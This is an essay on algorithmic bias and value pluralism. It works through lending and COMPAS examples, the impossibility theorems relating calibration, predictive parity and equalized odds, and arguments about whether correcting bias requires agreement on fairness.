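# Value pluralism and correcting algorithmic bias without agreement on fairness

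## What bias, fairness and value pluralism mean

Algorithmic bias is a difference in how a computer system treats groups of people, or in how well it works for them. Research on it has grown sharply since 2016, as banks, courts and employers have come to rely on systems that learn from records of past cases. People who agree that such a difference exists often still disagree about whether it is unfair. Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can conflict, is one explanation for why this disagreement lasts.

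*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) illustrates how the disagreement arises with a hypothetical bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The bank lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, group B, than to members of the majority, which adds to the racial gap in wealth. The lending gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B have weaker applications because they face discrimination in schooling, housing and work, and people with weaker applications are less likely to repay.

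Two people can accept every number in this case and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. One thinks it is unbiased because it correctly estimates who will repay. The other thinks it is biased because it deepens an inequality that injustice created, or because that injustice partly determines how likely people are to repay. Neither has made an arithmetic error, and a larger sample would not resolve their disagreement.

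Real mortgage lending is close to the invented case. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, report that US lenders denied about 18% of Black mortgage applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. A gap of about 2 percentage points remained after they controlled for credit score, debt, the size of the loan relative to the home's value and the recommendation of race-blind underwriting software. They attribute at least part of this gap to risk factors missing from their data. However, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) finds that for several groups, even an unrecorded factor as informative as the credit score would not eliminate the remaining gap. Such a gap might reflect the familiar kind of discrimination, in which lenders treat equal applicants unequally. The invented bank has no unexplained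 gap, so it raises only the harder question. Real lending raises that question too, because Bhutta and colleagues trace the differences in risk partly to discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labor market.

A gap that vanishes under controls also doesn't show that a model is unbiased. If a model never sees race, and an auditor controls for everything the model does see, the auditor will find no effect of race however badly the model performs. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, therefore compared profits across groups when they audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same from every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3% against 9.1% for women. The platform inferred race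 and gender from names and addresses, so the group figures are estimates. The researchers then built their own risk model from the platform's inputs, and it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. So anyone who calls the bank's algorithm unbiased must also know that its scores match actual repayment in each group. Muralidharan and colleagues grant that the scores match, but this does not settle the dispute.

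### How a model learns, and where someone can correct it

A developer building a model for a bank starts with records of earlier borrowers, their finances, and whether each one repaid. A learning program adjusts a formula until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and the resulting formula is the model. Given a new applicant, the model produces a score, say a 90% chance of repayment, and the bank picks a cut-off above which it lends. This procedure doesn't distinguish patterns that reflect prudent lending from patterns that reflect past injustice, because both help the formula fit the records.

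The developer's choice of which outcome to predict matters a great deal. The imagined bank predicts repayment. Another bank might predict what its own loan officers would have decided, which would make the officers' prejudices part of the target. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that a model trained on past mortgage decisions learns the racial bias along with the approval criteria, and can amplify the bias because it is optimized only for accuracy. For example, suppose officers turned down 60% of applicants of a certain kind. "Refuse" is then the most accurate single guess for such applicants, so a model that gives yes-or-no answers may refuse all of them.

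Someone who wants a different result can intervene at four points.

- Data: the developer can repair wrong records, collect missing ones, or change which facts about an applicant the model sees. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender to the inputs would correct the errors they had measured. It would also break US fair lending law, and since the platform prices by risk, it would tend to raise rates for Black borrowers and lower them for women.
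- Training objective: the developer can tell the program to minimise something besides error, for instance by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. The program then trades some overall accuracy for a smaller gap.
- Output threshold: the bank can keep the model and move the cut-off, for everybody or for one group.
- Use: the bank can leave scores and cut-off alone and change what follows from them. A low score might lead to an interview with a loan officer, or to a smaller loan, where it used to lead to a refusal.

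The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, adds the choice of problem to the start of this list, because some predictions are a mistake to attempt at all. She gives the example of predicting criminality from photographs of faces.

### Descriptive and normative bias

Stinson also describes a case in which the model is simply alphabetical order. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons to start. The same rule did no harm at a university exam Stinson once supervised. It filled one room with about 80 students, all but one of them Asian, but the room had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others.

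The rule sorted people by ethnicity both times, and only the first time did it do them any harm. Hence the need for two senses of "bias". Algorithmic bias in the descriptive sense is a measurable difference in how a system treats groups or performs for them, with no judgement yet that the difference is wrong. In the normative sense it is a difference of that kind that is wrong, so that someone ought to do something about it. The exam hall shows bias in the descriptive sense alone. (Toronto also shows the limits of correcting the data, which in this case would have meant giving children new surnames. The boards could have changed how they used the list.)

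Muralidharan and colleagues use a slightly narrower definition, under which a system is descriptively biased only if its predictions are more accurate for some groups than for others. The bank's algorithm might not be biased in this sense, because its estimates could be equally accurate for everyone. The wider definition is more useful here because the complaint against the bank is about who gets loans, and we can measure a gap in lending regardless of how accurate the scores are.

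They also doubt that anyone can use "biased" in the descriptive sense without implying blame. In most discussions the word is an accusation, so listeners will hear it as one, and using it neutrally might weaken a useful norm against discrimination. This is a good reason to say which sense one means, but it doesn't show that measuring a difference is the same as condemning it. Their point about the normative sense is important. Calling an algorithm biased in this sense makes a moral demand on whoever runs it, and they argue that a demand backed by power must be one nobody could reasonably reject.

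### The measures of fairness

A fairness measure is a statistical condition that compares a system's outputs or errors across groups. The literature contains at least eleven, and four come up often. Invented figures for the bank make these four easier to tell apart.

Suppose 1,000 people from the majority and 1,000 from group B apply to a bank for a loan. Every applicant has either a strong file or a weak one. In both groups, 90% of people with strong files would repay, as would 40% of those with weak files. The majority has 800 strong files and group B has 400. The bank lends to everyone with a strong file and no one else. A "positive" is a prediction that the applicant will repay.

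| | What happens | Majority | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | The bank lends and the borrower repays | 720 | 360 |
| False positive | The bank lends and the borrower defaults | 80 | 40 |
| False negative | The bank refuses someone who would have repaid | 80 | 240 |
| True negative | The bank refuses someone who would have defaulted | 120 | 360 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question, is 80% for the majority and 60% for group B. A real bank would know only the first two rows, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

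Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group receive the positive decision. The bank lends to 80% of the majority and 40% of group B, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given risk score who have the outcome equal that score. The bank passes because it gives strong files a score of 90% and weak files a score of 40%, and those are the true shares of people who have the outcome in both groups.

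Predictive parity requires that, among the people the system flags as positive, the same share have the outcome in every group. The bank meets this criterion too, because 90% of the people who get loans in each group repay.

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and the bank meets neither requirement. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome, here repayment, whom the system misses. Among those who would have repaid, the bank refuses 80 of 800 in the majority, or 10%, and 240 of 600 in group B, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly predicts will have it. Among those who would default, the bank lends to 80 of 200 in the majority, or 40%, and to 40 of 400 in group B, or 10%.

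The false positive rate is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes it as a share of everyone the system predicts to have the trait, but that ratio is usually called the false discovery rate. In this example, the false discovery rate is 10% in both groups, so a reader who used it would conclude that the bank's false positive rates are equal, when they differ by a factor of four.

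So the two people who disagreed about the loan could each cite a measure of fairness. People disagreed in the same way about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Computer scientists then proved that no imperfect system can satisfy both sides' measures when base rates differ between groups.

The old precept "treat like cases alike" does not settle the choice either. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that the precept is incomplete without a standard for which cases are alike. The bank treats like cases alike if applicants are alike when their files match, but not if they are alike when they would repay, because it turns away a far larger share of the good payers in group B.

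### Monism, pluralism and relativism

Choosing that standard means deciding what matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, monists claim that there is only one ultimate value, while pluralists claim that there are several, which do not reduce to each other or to some higher value. A looser form of monism allows several values if they can all be ranked on a single scale. Moral relativism, which concerns a separate question, is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture, a framework or a person.

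A monist who thinks that well-being is the only ultimate value would judge the bank's algorithm by adding up how much borrowers gain from loans, how much defaults hurt them and the lender, and how a widening wealth gap affects people's lives. On this view, the total determines whether the bank should change its algorithm. It could support either side but not both, so if people still disagree, someone has miscounted or has the wrong value.

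A pluralist can say that each party has identified a real value. One is treating applicants of equal risk equally, and the other is not adding to a disadvantage that injustice produced. The bank may be unable to honor both fully, in which case something of value is lost even if it chooses well. Pluralists need to explain how to compare such values, and they disagree about the explanation. Some think there is still a best choice in a case like this, while others think the two values have no common scale and neither outweighs the other.

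For a relativist, "the algorithm is biased" is true by one party's standards and false by the other's, and no independent standard determines who is right. A pluralist need not accept this. If avoiding inherited disadvantage really is a value, then a banker who gives it no weight is making a mistake, whatever people in the banker's culture believe.

Value pluralism is a claim about values, so a survey showing that people disagree about fairness would not establish it. In a 2023 article, Blum treats monism and pluralism as opposing theses about how many values exist at the most fundamental level, and counting opinions does not directly answer that question. People could disagree even if pluralism were false, since one monist may be convinced that only well-being matters and another that only liberty does. Pluralism could also be true in a society where everybody agreed on how banks should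 lend, because they might all be weighing several distinct values in the same way. Lasting disagreement is some evidence for pluralism, but rather weak evidence, because self-interest, bad reasoning and different information also produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates moral pluralism from political pluralism, which concerns how far governments may restrict people's freedom and often goes by the same name.

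### Which corrections need agreement

Some corrections to the bank's algorithm require much more agreement than others. If a clerk had entered some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, someone could want the records fixed without having heard of equalized odds. But if the bank wanted to lend to 80% of group B, as it does to the majority, it would have to accept 400 more applicants, all with weak files, of whom 160 would repay and 240 would default. Whether that makes the bank fairer depends on what fairness is, and on how much it counts against the harm a default does to the borrower. The change that Coots and colleagues considered raises a different difficulty, because it makes the scores more accurate by treating applicants differently according to race and gender.

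"Agreement" can also mean more than one thing. People may agree on a definition of fairness, or they may agree only that a particular difference should be removed, each for their own reasons. Which corrections, if any, require a shared definition of fairness, which require only the narrower agreement, and which require no agreement at all?

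## Why fairness measures conflict, and the view that only one of them counts

The usual measures of fairness do not always give the same result, as became widely known in 2016 through the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. If they always did, people could do without a shared definition of fairness.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores a defendant from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire, and does not use race as an input. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with what defendants later did in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". The reporters treated any higher score as a prediction of reoffending and searched public records for a new arrest within two years.

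| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those flagged who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

A positive is now a prediction that someone will reoffend. Someone wrongly labelled positive may go to jail, whereas in the bank example such a person got a loan.

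ProPublica objected to the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a score above "low", and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have a low one. Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test and preferred predictive parity, which COMPAS nearly meets, since flagged defendants were rearrested about equally often in both groups. Other defenders of the tool pointed to calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed from the same data that COMPAS is roughly calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

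According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this mistake changes the share of flagged people who reoffend but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the basis of the complaint. Differences in age and criminal record do not fully explain the gap between Black and white defendants. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above "low" were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

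### Where the conflict comes from

Chouldechova showed that some gap in error rates was unavoidable. Her argument relates four quantities within one group: the base rate (p), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Predictive parity requires this share to be equal across groups.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

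FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any tool and any data. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, p/(1 − p) is the only term on the right-hand side that differs between them, so their false positive rates must also differ.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group reoffend, and a fifth of the second.

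In the 50% group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 400 of them and misses 100. Those 400 make up 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, 100 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 100/500, or 20%.

In the 20% group, 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 160 of them and misses 40. Those 160 make up 80% of the 200 people it flags, so it flags 40 wrongly. Since 800 people in this group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40/800, or 5%.

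The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the 50% group as in the 20% group, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

Equalizing the false positive rates means giving up something else. If PPV stays at 80% and the 50% group's false positive rate falls to 5%, the tool can make only 25 false positives in that group, and so only 100 true positives. It then misses 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Raising the 20% group's false positive rate to 20% instead is impossible at that PPV, because 160 false positives would require 640 true positives, and the group has only 200 reoffenders. The remaining option is to let PPV differ. If both error rates are 20% in both groups, the tool flags 160 reoffenders and 160 non-reoffenders in the 20% group, so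 a flagged person has a 50% chance of reoffending in that group and an 80% chance in the other.

The recidivism rates in the COMPAS data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that if a flag had to be equally reliable for both groups (equal PPV), lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. She suggests that letting PPV differ may be better, at least in some cases.

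The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool predicts perfectly. The equation also allows a tool to satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds with unequal base rates if it never flags anyone wrongly. Such a tool has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it could still miss 20% of reoffenders in each. But it would not be calibrated, because unflagged people would reoffend at different rates in different groups. In the example above, 100 of the 600 unflagged people in the 50% group would reoffend (17%), against 40 of 840 in the 20% group (5%).

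Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this gap with a theorem about tools that give each person a probability. They required calibration within groups, and they also required that reoffenders have the same average score in every group, and that non-reoffenders do too. The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. For the two groups above:

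500x + 500y = 500

800x + 200y = 200

Since x and y have to be the same in both groups, both equations must hold at once, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be equivalent and other solutions would exist, such as giving everyone the base rate as a score. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as to software.

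Measuring benefits instead of errors doesn't avoid the conflict. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves similar results for measures that compare how much each group gains from an allocation.

### Approximate equality

These results concern exact equality, but few people would call a tool unfair because its error rates differed by one percentage point between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) required only that PPV and the two error rates be close. They found that many combinations of these values fall within a margin of 5 percentage points when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

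They also derived a formula for an easier case, with overall accuracy in place of PPV. If m is the margin and d is the difference in base rates, the share of possible pairs of error rates that qualify is 4m/d − 4m²/d². With a 5-point margin, all pairs qualify when base rates differ by 10 points, and 56% qualify when they differ by 30.

They then tested the idea on five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and US survey data. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race, a program looked for a set of people to flag that would keep all three measures close without making the flags less reliable. It failed completely for only three pairings. One was a German exam on which 27% of rural pupils had the outcome, against 9% of urban pupils. The size of the gap matters, but so does how close the rates are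 to 50%, because solutions are more plentiful there. The program succeeded on a US travel-time outcome whose rates differed by 21 points between racial groups but were nearer to 50%.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the program had data on everyone's actual outcome when it chose whom to flag, which a court or a bank doesn't have. Bell and colleagues showed that suitable predictions exist, but they say that finding a model that makes them is a further problem.

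Approximate equality was arithmetically possible in the COMPAS case, which started the dispute. If the tool had flagged 900 of the 1,901 Black reoffenders and 510 of the 1,795 Black non-reoffenders, and the white defendants' results had stayed the same, PPV and both error rates would each have been within 5 points across the two groups. The tool would have wrongly flagged 510 Black defendants instead of 805, but it would have missed 1,001 Black reoffenders instead of 532. People would still disagree about whether that result was worth having.

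In the worked example, even this much requires a better tool. Suppose PPV rises to 85% and the false negative rate to 25% in the group with a 50% base rate, which uses up the 5-point margin on both measures. The false positive rates are still 13% and 5%, which is 8 points apart. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved in general that their conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The two papers are consistent, because base rates that differ by 10 points are approximately equal for many purposes.

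### Beliefs about how the data arose

The base rates discussed so far may not match actual rates of offending, because COMPAS data record arrests, not offenses. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a fairness measure computed from arrests may be misleading.

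Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that the choice of measure depends on beliefs of this kind. A college may want to admit people with intelligence and grit, but it can see only test scores and survey answers. Friedler and colleagues call the traits the "construct space", the data the "observed space" and the results the "decision space". Nobody can inspect the construct space directly, so judging whether a procedure is fair requires an assumption about that space.

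One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the data represent the traits accurately, with little error. A college can then treat similar applicants similarly by treating similar files similarly. Another assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant traits. Any large gap in test scores must then come from how the scores were produced, and demographic parity compensates for it by equalizing admission rates across groups.

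Each method goes wrong if the other assumption is true. Equalizing results puts weaker applicants ahead of stronger ones when the files are accurate, and if the files understate one group's abilities, treating similar files similarly carries that error into the admissions decision. Friedler and colleagues conclude that researchers should state their assumptions about the data, because the choice of method must match those assumptions.

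They also allow another reading of "we're all equal", on which the groups really do differ, but because of circumstances outside people's control, so the difference should not count. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but people are disagreeing about different things. Better evidence could help settle whether a test understates one group's ability. The invented bank raises the moral question instead, because everyone accepts that its files are accurate and some people object to counting what the files record.

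This is a good explanation of why people who want demographic parity and people who want similar files treated similarly misunderstand each other. It doesn't resolve the COMPAS dispute, because the equation would still apply to base rates of 51% and 39% even if arrests recorded offending perfectly. The two assumptions also don't cover every possibility. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that groups might really differ while the data exaggerate the difference.

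### The case for calibration alone

These conflicts need not trouble someone who thinks that only one of the measures matters to fairness. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 measures, and if 19 of them are irrelevant to fairness, conflicts among the 20 hardly matter.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that, of the statistical measures he examined, only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. His main argument uses an example in which people in two rooms toss coins with different biases. An algorithm uses each coin's true chance of landing heads as its score, and predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%.

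To use invented numbers, suppose each room holds 100 people. In room A, half the coins have an 80% chance of heads and half have a 20% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. About 50 coins land heads in each room.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of predicted heads that land heads | 80% | 60% |

No one in room B seems to have grounds for complaint. The algorithm gave each person the best possible prediction without considering which room they were in. Yet it violates both equalized odds and predictive parity. Since a fair algorithm can violate these two measures, neither is necessary for fairness. The example doesn't rule out calibration, because coins with a score of 80% land heads 80% of the time in both rooms.

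The base rates are equal in this example, so the theorem doesn't rule out satisfying all the measures together. The algorithm could do so by giving everyone a score of 50%, but this would be undesirable because it would discard all the information about the coins.

Hedden also gives a direct reason for requiring calibration. If a score of 70% meant a 70% chance of reoffending in one group and a 50% chance in another, the same score would indicate a different risk depending on a person's group. Hedden regards this as treating people differently because of their group, which is a plausible explanation of why it is wrong.

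In the COMPAS dispute, this argument helps those who defended the tool as calibrated. It doesn't help Northpointe's own defense, which relied on predictive parity, because the coin example counts against that measure too. Nor does it show that COMPAS is fair, since calibration may be necessary for fairness without being sufficient. A tool that gave every member of the 50% group a score of 50% and every member of the 20% group a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated, even though it judged people only by their group.

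### Objections to calibration alone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Hedden. In one, published in 2025, Hu argues that calibration doesn't achieve what Hedden values it for. A tool can be calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, but everyone belongs to many groups, and a tool that isn't perfectly accurate can't be calibrated for all of them. The same score therefore means different things for some groups. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of the women. Someone who checked calibration only by race would miss this difference and conclude that a high score meant much the same for everyone.

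One reasonable response is to require calibration only for groups that matter, such as those defined by race and sex. We can't identify those groups from the coin example, because we would need to look at how societies have treated people, and the example was designed to leave that out.

Eva, another philosopher who understands fairness in terms of accuracy, proposes "base rate tracking". The average score in each group should mirror the group's base rate, so that differences in scores between groups match real differences in risk. Calibrated scores always meet this requirement, but so do some terrible ones. A tool could give a score of 100% to the 500 people in the 50% group who will not reoffend and 0% to the 500 who will, and the average would be exactly right. Base rate tracking could therefore be at most one part of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a reason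 to doubt that fairness always requires differences in risk to count. Airports scan everyone's bags although some passengers are less likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and most people think this is fairer than picking out the risky ones.

Lazar and Stone reject using rooms as stand-ins for social groups. On their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, and if someone could improve it for the disadvantaged group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for the other. They argue that a person who relies on a model that works badly for people already harmed by injustice helps to keep that injustice going. They accept that this reason depends on history and would not apply in every logically possible world. Nobody in room B is there because of past injustice, so the coin example doesn't count against their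 view.

Their test is attractive because it requires an improvement where one is available, but doesn't require equality. People would still have to agree on what accuracy is and how much loss to the other group is unreasonable. From ProPublica's counts, COMPAS predicted correctly for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, which suggests a small shortfall for Black defendants. But when the reporters measured how well the scores ranked pairs of defendants by risk, the figures were practically identical, at 62.3% and 62.5%.

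Other critics, Babic and Johnson King, think that fairness requires the people who use a tool to care equally about each group. They look for evidence of unequal care in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If a court accepts many false positives to avoid one false negative in group X, but only a few in group Y, it seems to care less about wrongly jailing members of X. COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants.

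The ratio is hard to interpret, so this is less damning than it looks. In the worked example the ratio is 1 in both groups, so the tool passes the equal-care test even though its false positive rates are 20% and 5%. Adjusting the tool to satisfy equalized odds, with both error rates at 20% in each group, would leave the ratio at 1 in the 50% group but raise it to 4 in the 20% group (160 false positives and 40 false negatives). For this reason Hellman, who also takes the ratio seriously, treats a difference in it as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Babic and Johnson King likewise claim only that a difference is prima facie evidence of unfairness.

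The harm an error does also depends on how the score is used. If a high COMPAS score led to an offer of help with housing or addiction, a false positive would benefit the defendant. Long argues that fair treatment means giving equal weight to the harm errors do to each group, and that a decision-maker should set different thresholds where that harm differs. A statistic computed only from scores and outcomes cannot measure this harm.

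Beigang tries to reconcile the two sides by checking predictive parity and equalized odds among matched people, who come from different groups but are alike in every respect except the one at issue, such as race. Matching removes the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer rules out satisfying both measures. The invented bank would pass this test, because among applicants with the same mix of strong and weak files, it refuses good payers from group B exactly as often as good payers from the majority.

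That result shows why the proposal will not satisfy everyone. The person who objected to the bank complained that injustice had given members of B weaker files, and matching on files removes that difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper problem: race and sex may not be separable from the traits used for matching. On their account, if society steers men toward mathematics and women away from it, majoring in mathematics is part of what it is to be a man, so comparing men and women with the same degree doesn't isolate sex. Even someone who doubts this account has to decide which differences to match on, and that decision raises the original question again.

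Hedden's argument still refutes the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in every possible case. It doesn't show that they are harmless, or that they are poor evidence of unfairness in a county with Broward's history. Someone who accepts that only calibration is necessary for fair prediction can also consistently think that fairness is one value among several, and that a court should not jail people based on predictions, even fair ones.

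### Changing what the scores lead to

Chouldechova provides a way to see how much of the harm the theorem actually governs. She considers a simple rule under which everyone whom a tool flags gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups in the average penalty is then:

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (difference in false positive rates)

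If a flag added 60 days in jail, the 21-point gap in the COMPAS data would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend spent about 13 more days there, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. The theorem limits how far the gap in false positive rates can shrink while PPV and the false negative rate stay equal across groups. It does not limit the size of the penalty, and it takes the base rates as given.

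Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, bases a program of reform on these two omissions. He calls the usual approach "formal" algorithmic fairness because it examines one decision and ignores what comes before and after. Even a perfect risk tool would disappoint him. It would satisfy every error measure, but in the worked example it would flag 500 people in one group and 200 in the other. If the difference came from past oppression, courts would be jailing people for the effects of that oppression while appearing fair.

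Green's "substantive" alternative has two parts. The relational response is to reduce the disparities that exist before anyone is scored, for instance through education, welfare and affordable housing. Green cites evidence that all three reduce crime. The structural response is to reduce the harm that follows from a bad score. Green reports that several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Other jurisdictions respond to high risk with support instead of jail.

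"Escape" slightly overstates what this achieves, because the equation still holds in a society that follows Green's advice. The relational response moves base rates closer together, toward the equal rates that the theorem already allows as an exception, and the structural response makes the remaining errors less harmful. These reforms don't avoid disagreement about values either. Someone who thinks that pretrial detention protects the public will not accept its abolition as a neutral way around a statistical problem. The reforms also take time, and a judge with a hearing tomorrow can't wait for better schools. But Green is right that people have treated a constraint on one kind of statistic as if it were a constraint on justice.

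The theorem also allows the tool itself to be improved. Suppose the developer of the tool in the worked example raises its PPV from 80% to 90% and halves its false negative rate to 10%. False positives fall from 100 to 50 in the 50% group and from 40 to 20 in the 20% group, and missed reoffenders fall by the same numbers. The false positive rates are now 10% and 2.5%, so equalized odds still fails, but each group has half as many errors of each kind. ProPublica and Northpointe could both prefer the new tool without agreeing on what makes a tool fair. Such comparisons give only a partial ranking of systems, since many changes help one group but harm another, or reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

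Someone then has to choose between the measures, and the theorem doesn't determine which one. Wong takes this as a reason to treat the choice as political. Hedden can accept the mathematics and still hold that calibration is the only measure fairness requires, so the theorem doesn't prove that fairness is relative or that there are several kinds of it. Whether Wong or Hedden is right, a county that wanted to jail fewer people who would not have reoffended could start by detaining fewer people for minor charges.

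## The relativist view: no correction without someone's values

A county that detains fewer people for minor charges acts on a view about what matters, and so does a bank that moves its cut-off to lend to more of group B. Some people conclude that correcting an algorithm only replaces one set of values with another, so nobody is entitled to do it. US officials made a similar complaint when they called debiasing ideological. People who draw this conclusion usually conflate three claims.

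- Disagreement: people hold different views about what makes an algorithm fair.
- Relativism: "this algorithm is biased" is true or false only relative to a framework, such as a culture's moral code.
- No standing: nobody is entitled to impose a correction on people who reject the values behind it.

Surveys confirm that people disagree, but this is a fact about their opinions, whereas relativism is a theory about moral claims. "No standing" is itself a moral claim about what people may do to one another. None of these three follows directly from another. Someone who thinks Hedden is right about calibration rejects relativism, but might still think that regulators shouldn't force calibration on a bank that disagrees. Muralidharan and colleagues also oppose imposing controversial accounts of bias, for reasons that don't depend on relativism.

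### From disagreement to inaction

An argument that starts from disagreement and ends with "no standing" needs extra premises. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. To call a system biased, in the sense that demands correction, is to say that it departs from a norm.
2. People who agree on all the facts about a system still disagree about which norm it should meet.
3. No standard outside every framework shows which norm is correct, so "this system is biased" is true relative to some frameworks and false relative to others.
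4. Whoever corrects the system applies one framework's norm to people who reject it.
5. Nobody may impose on others a norm that is correct only relative to the imposer's own framework.

Therefore, nobody has standing to impose a correction.

This argument is better than just saying that people disagree and should therefore leave the algorithm alone. It sets aside disputes that better data would settle, such as whether arrest records overstate one group's offending, and relies on cases like the invented bank, where both sides accept every number. It also explains why a correction would be objectionable, namely that the person who makes it has no better claim to be right than the person who has to live with it.

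### Bias as a departure from a norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* that typical cases of bias involve systematic departures from genuine norms, which supports the first premise. Kishore (2024), reviewing Kelly's book *Bias*, gives the example of an Uber driver who accepts bookings from everyone except Black women. The driver systematically breaks a norm against discrimination. A driver who cancelled bookings at random would be unreliable but not biased.

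On this account, someone can reject a charge of bias by denying that the departure from the norm happened, that it was systematic, or that the norm is genuine. Northpointe took the last option when it replied that ProPublica had judged COMPAS by the wrong test. Johnson (2024) explains in *Varieties of Bias* that people who accuse someone of bias are saying that the person has not met what the accusers regard as the correct standard. A dispute about which norms are genuine therefore becomes a dispute about who is biased.

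Kelly uses this to explain why accusations of bias often provoke the same accusation in return. A defender of COMPAS who rejects equal error rates as a norm will think that critics who keep applying it are systematically misjudging risk tools, and so are biased themselves. People also tend to think they are less biased than others, because they check their own conduct against norms they already accept, and usually pass. A developer who audits a model using only the fairness measure that guided its design could find it unbiased for the same reason.

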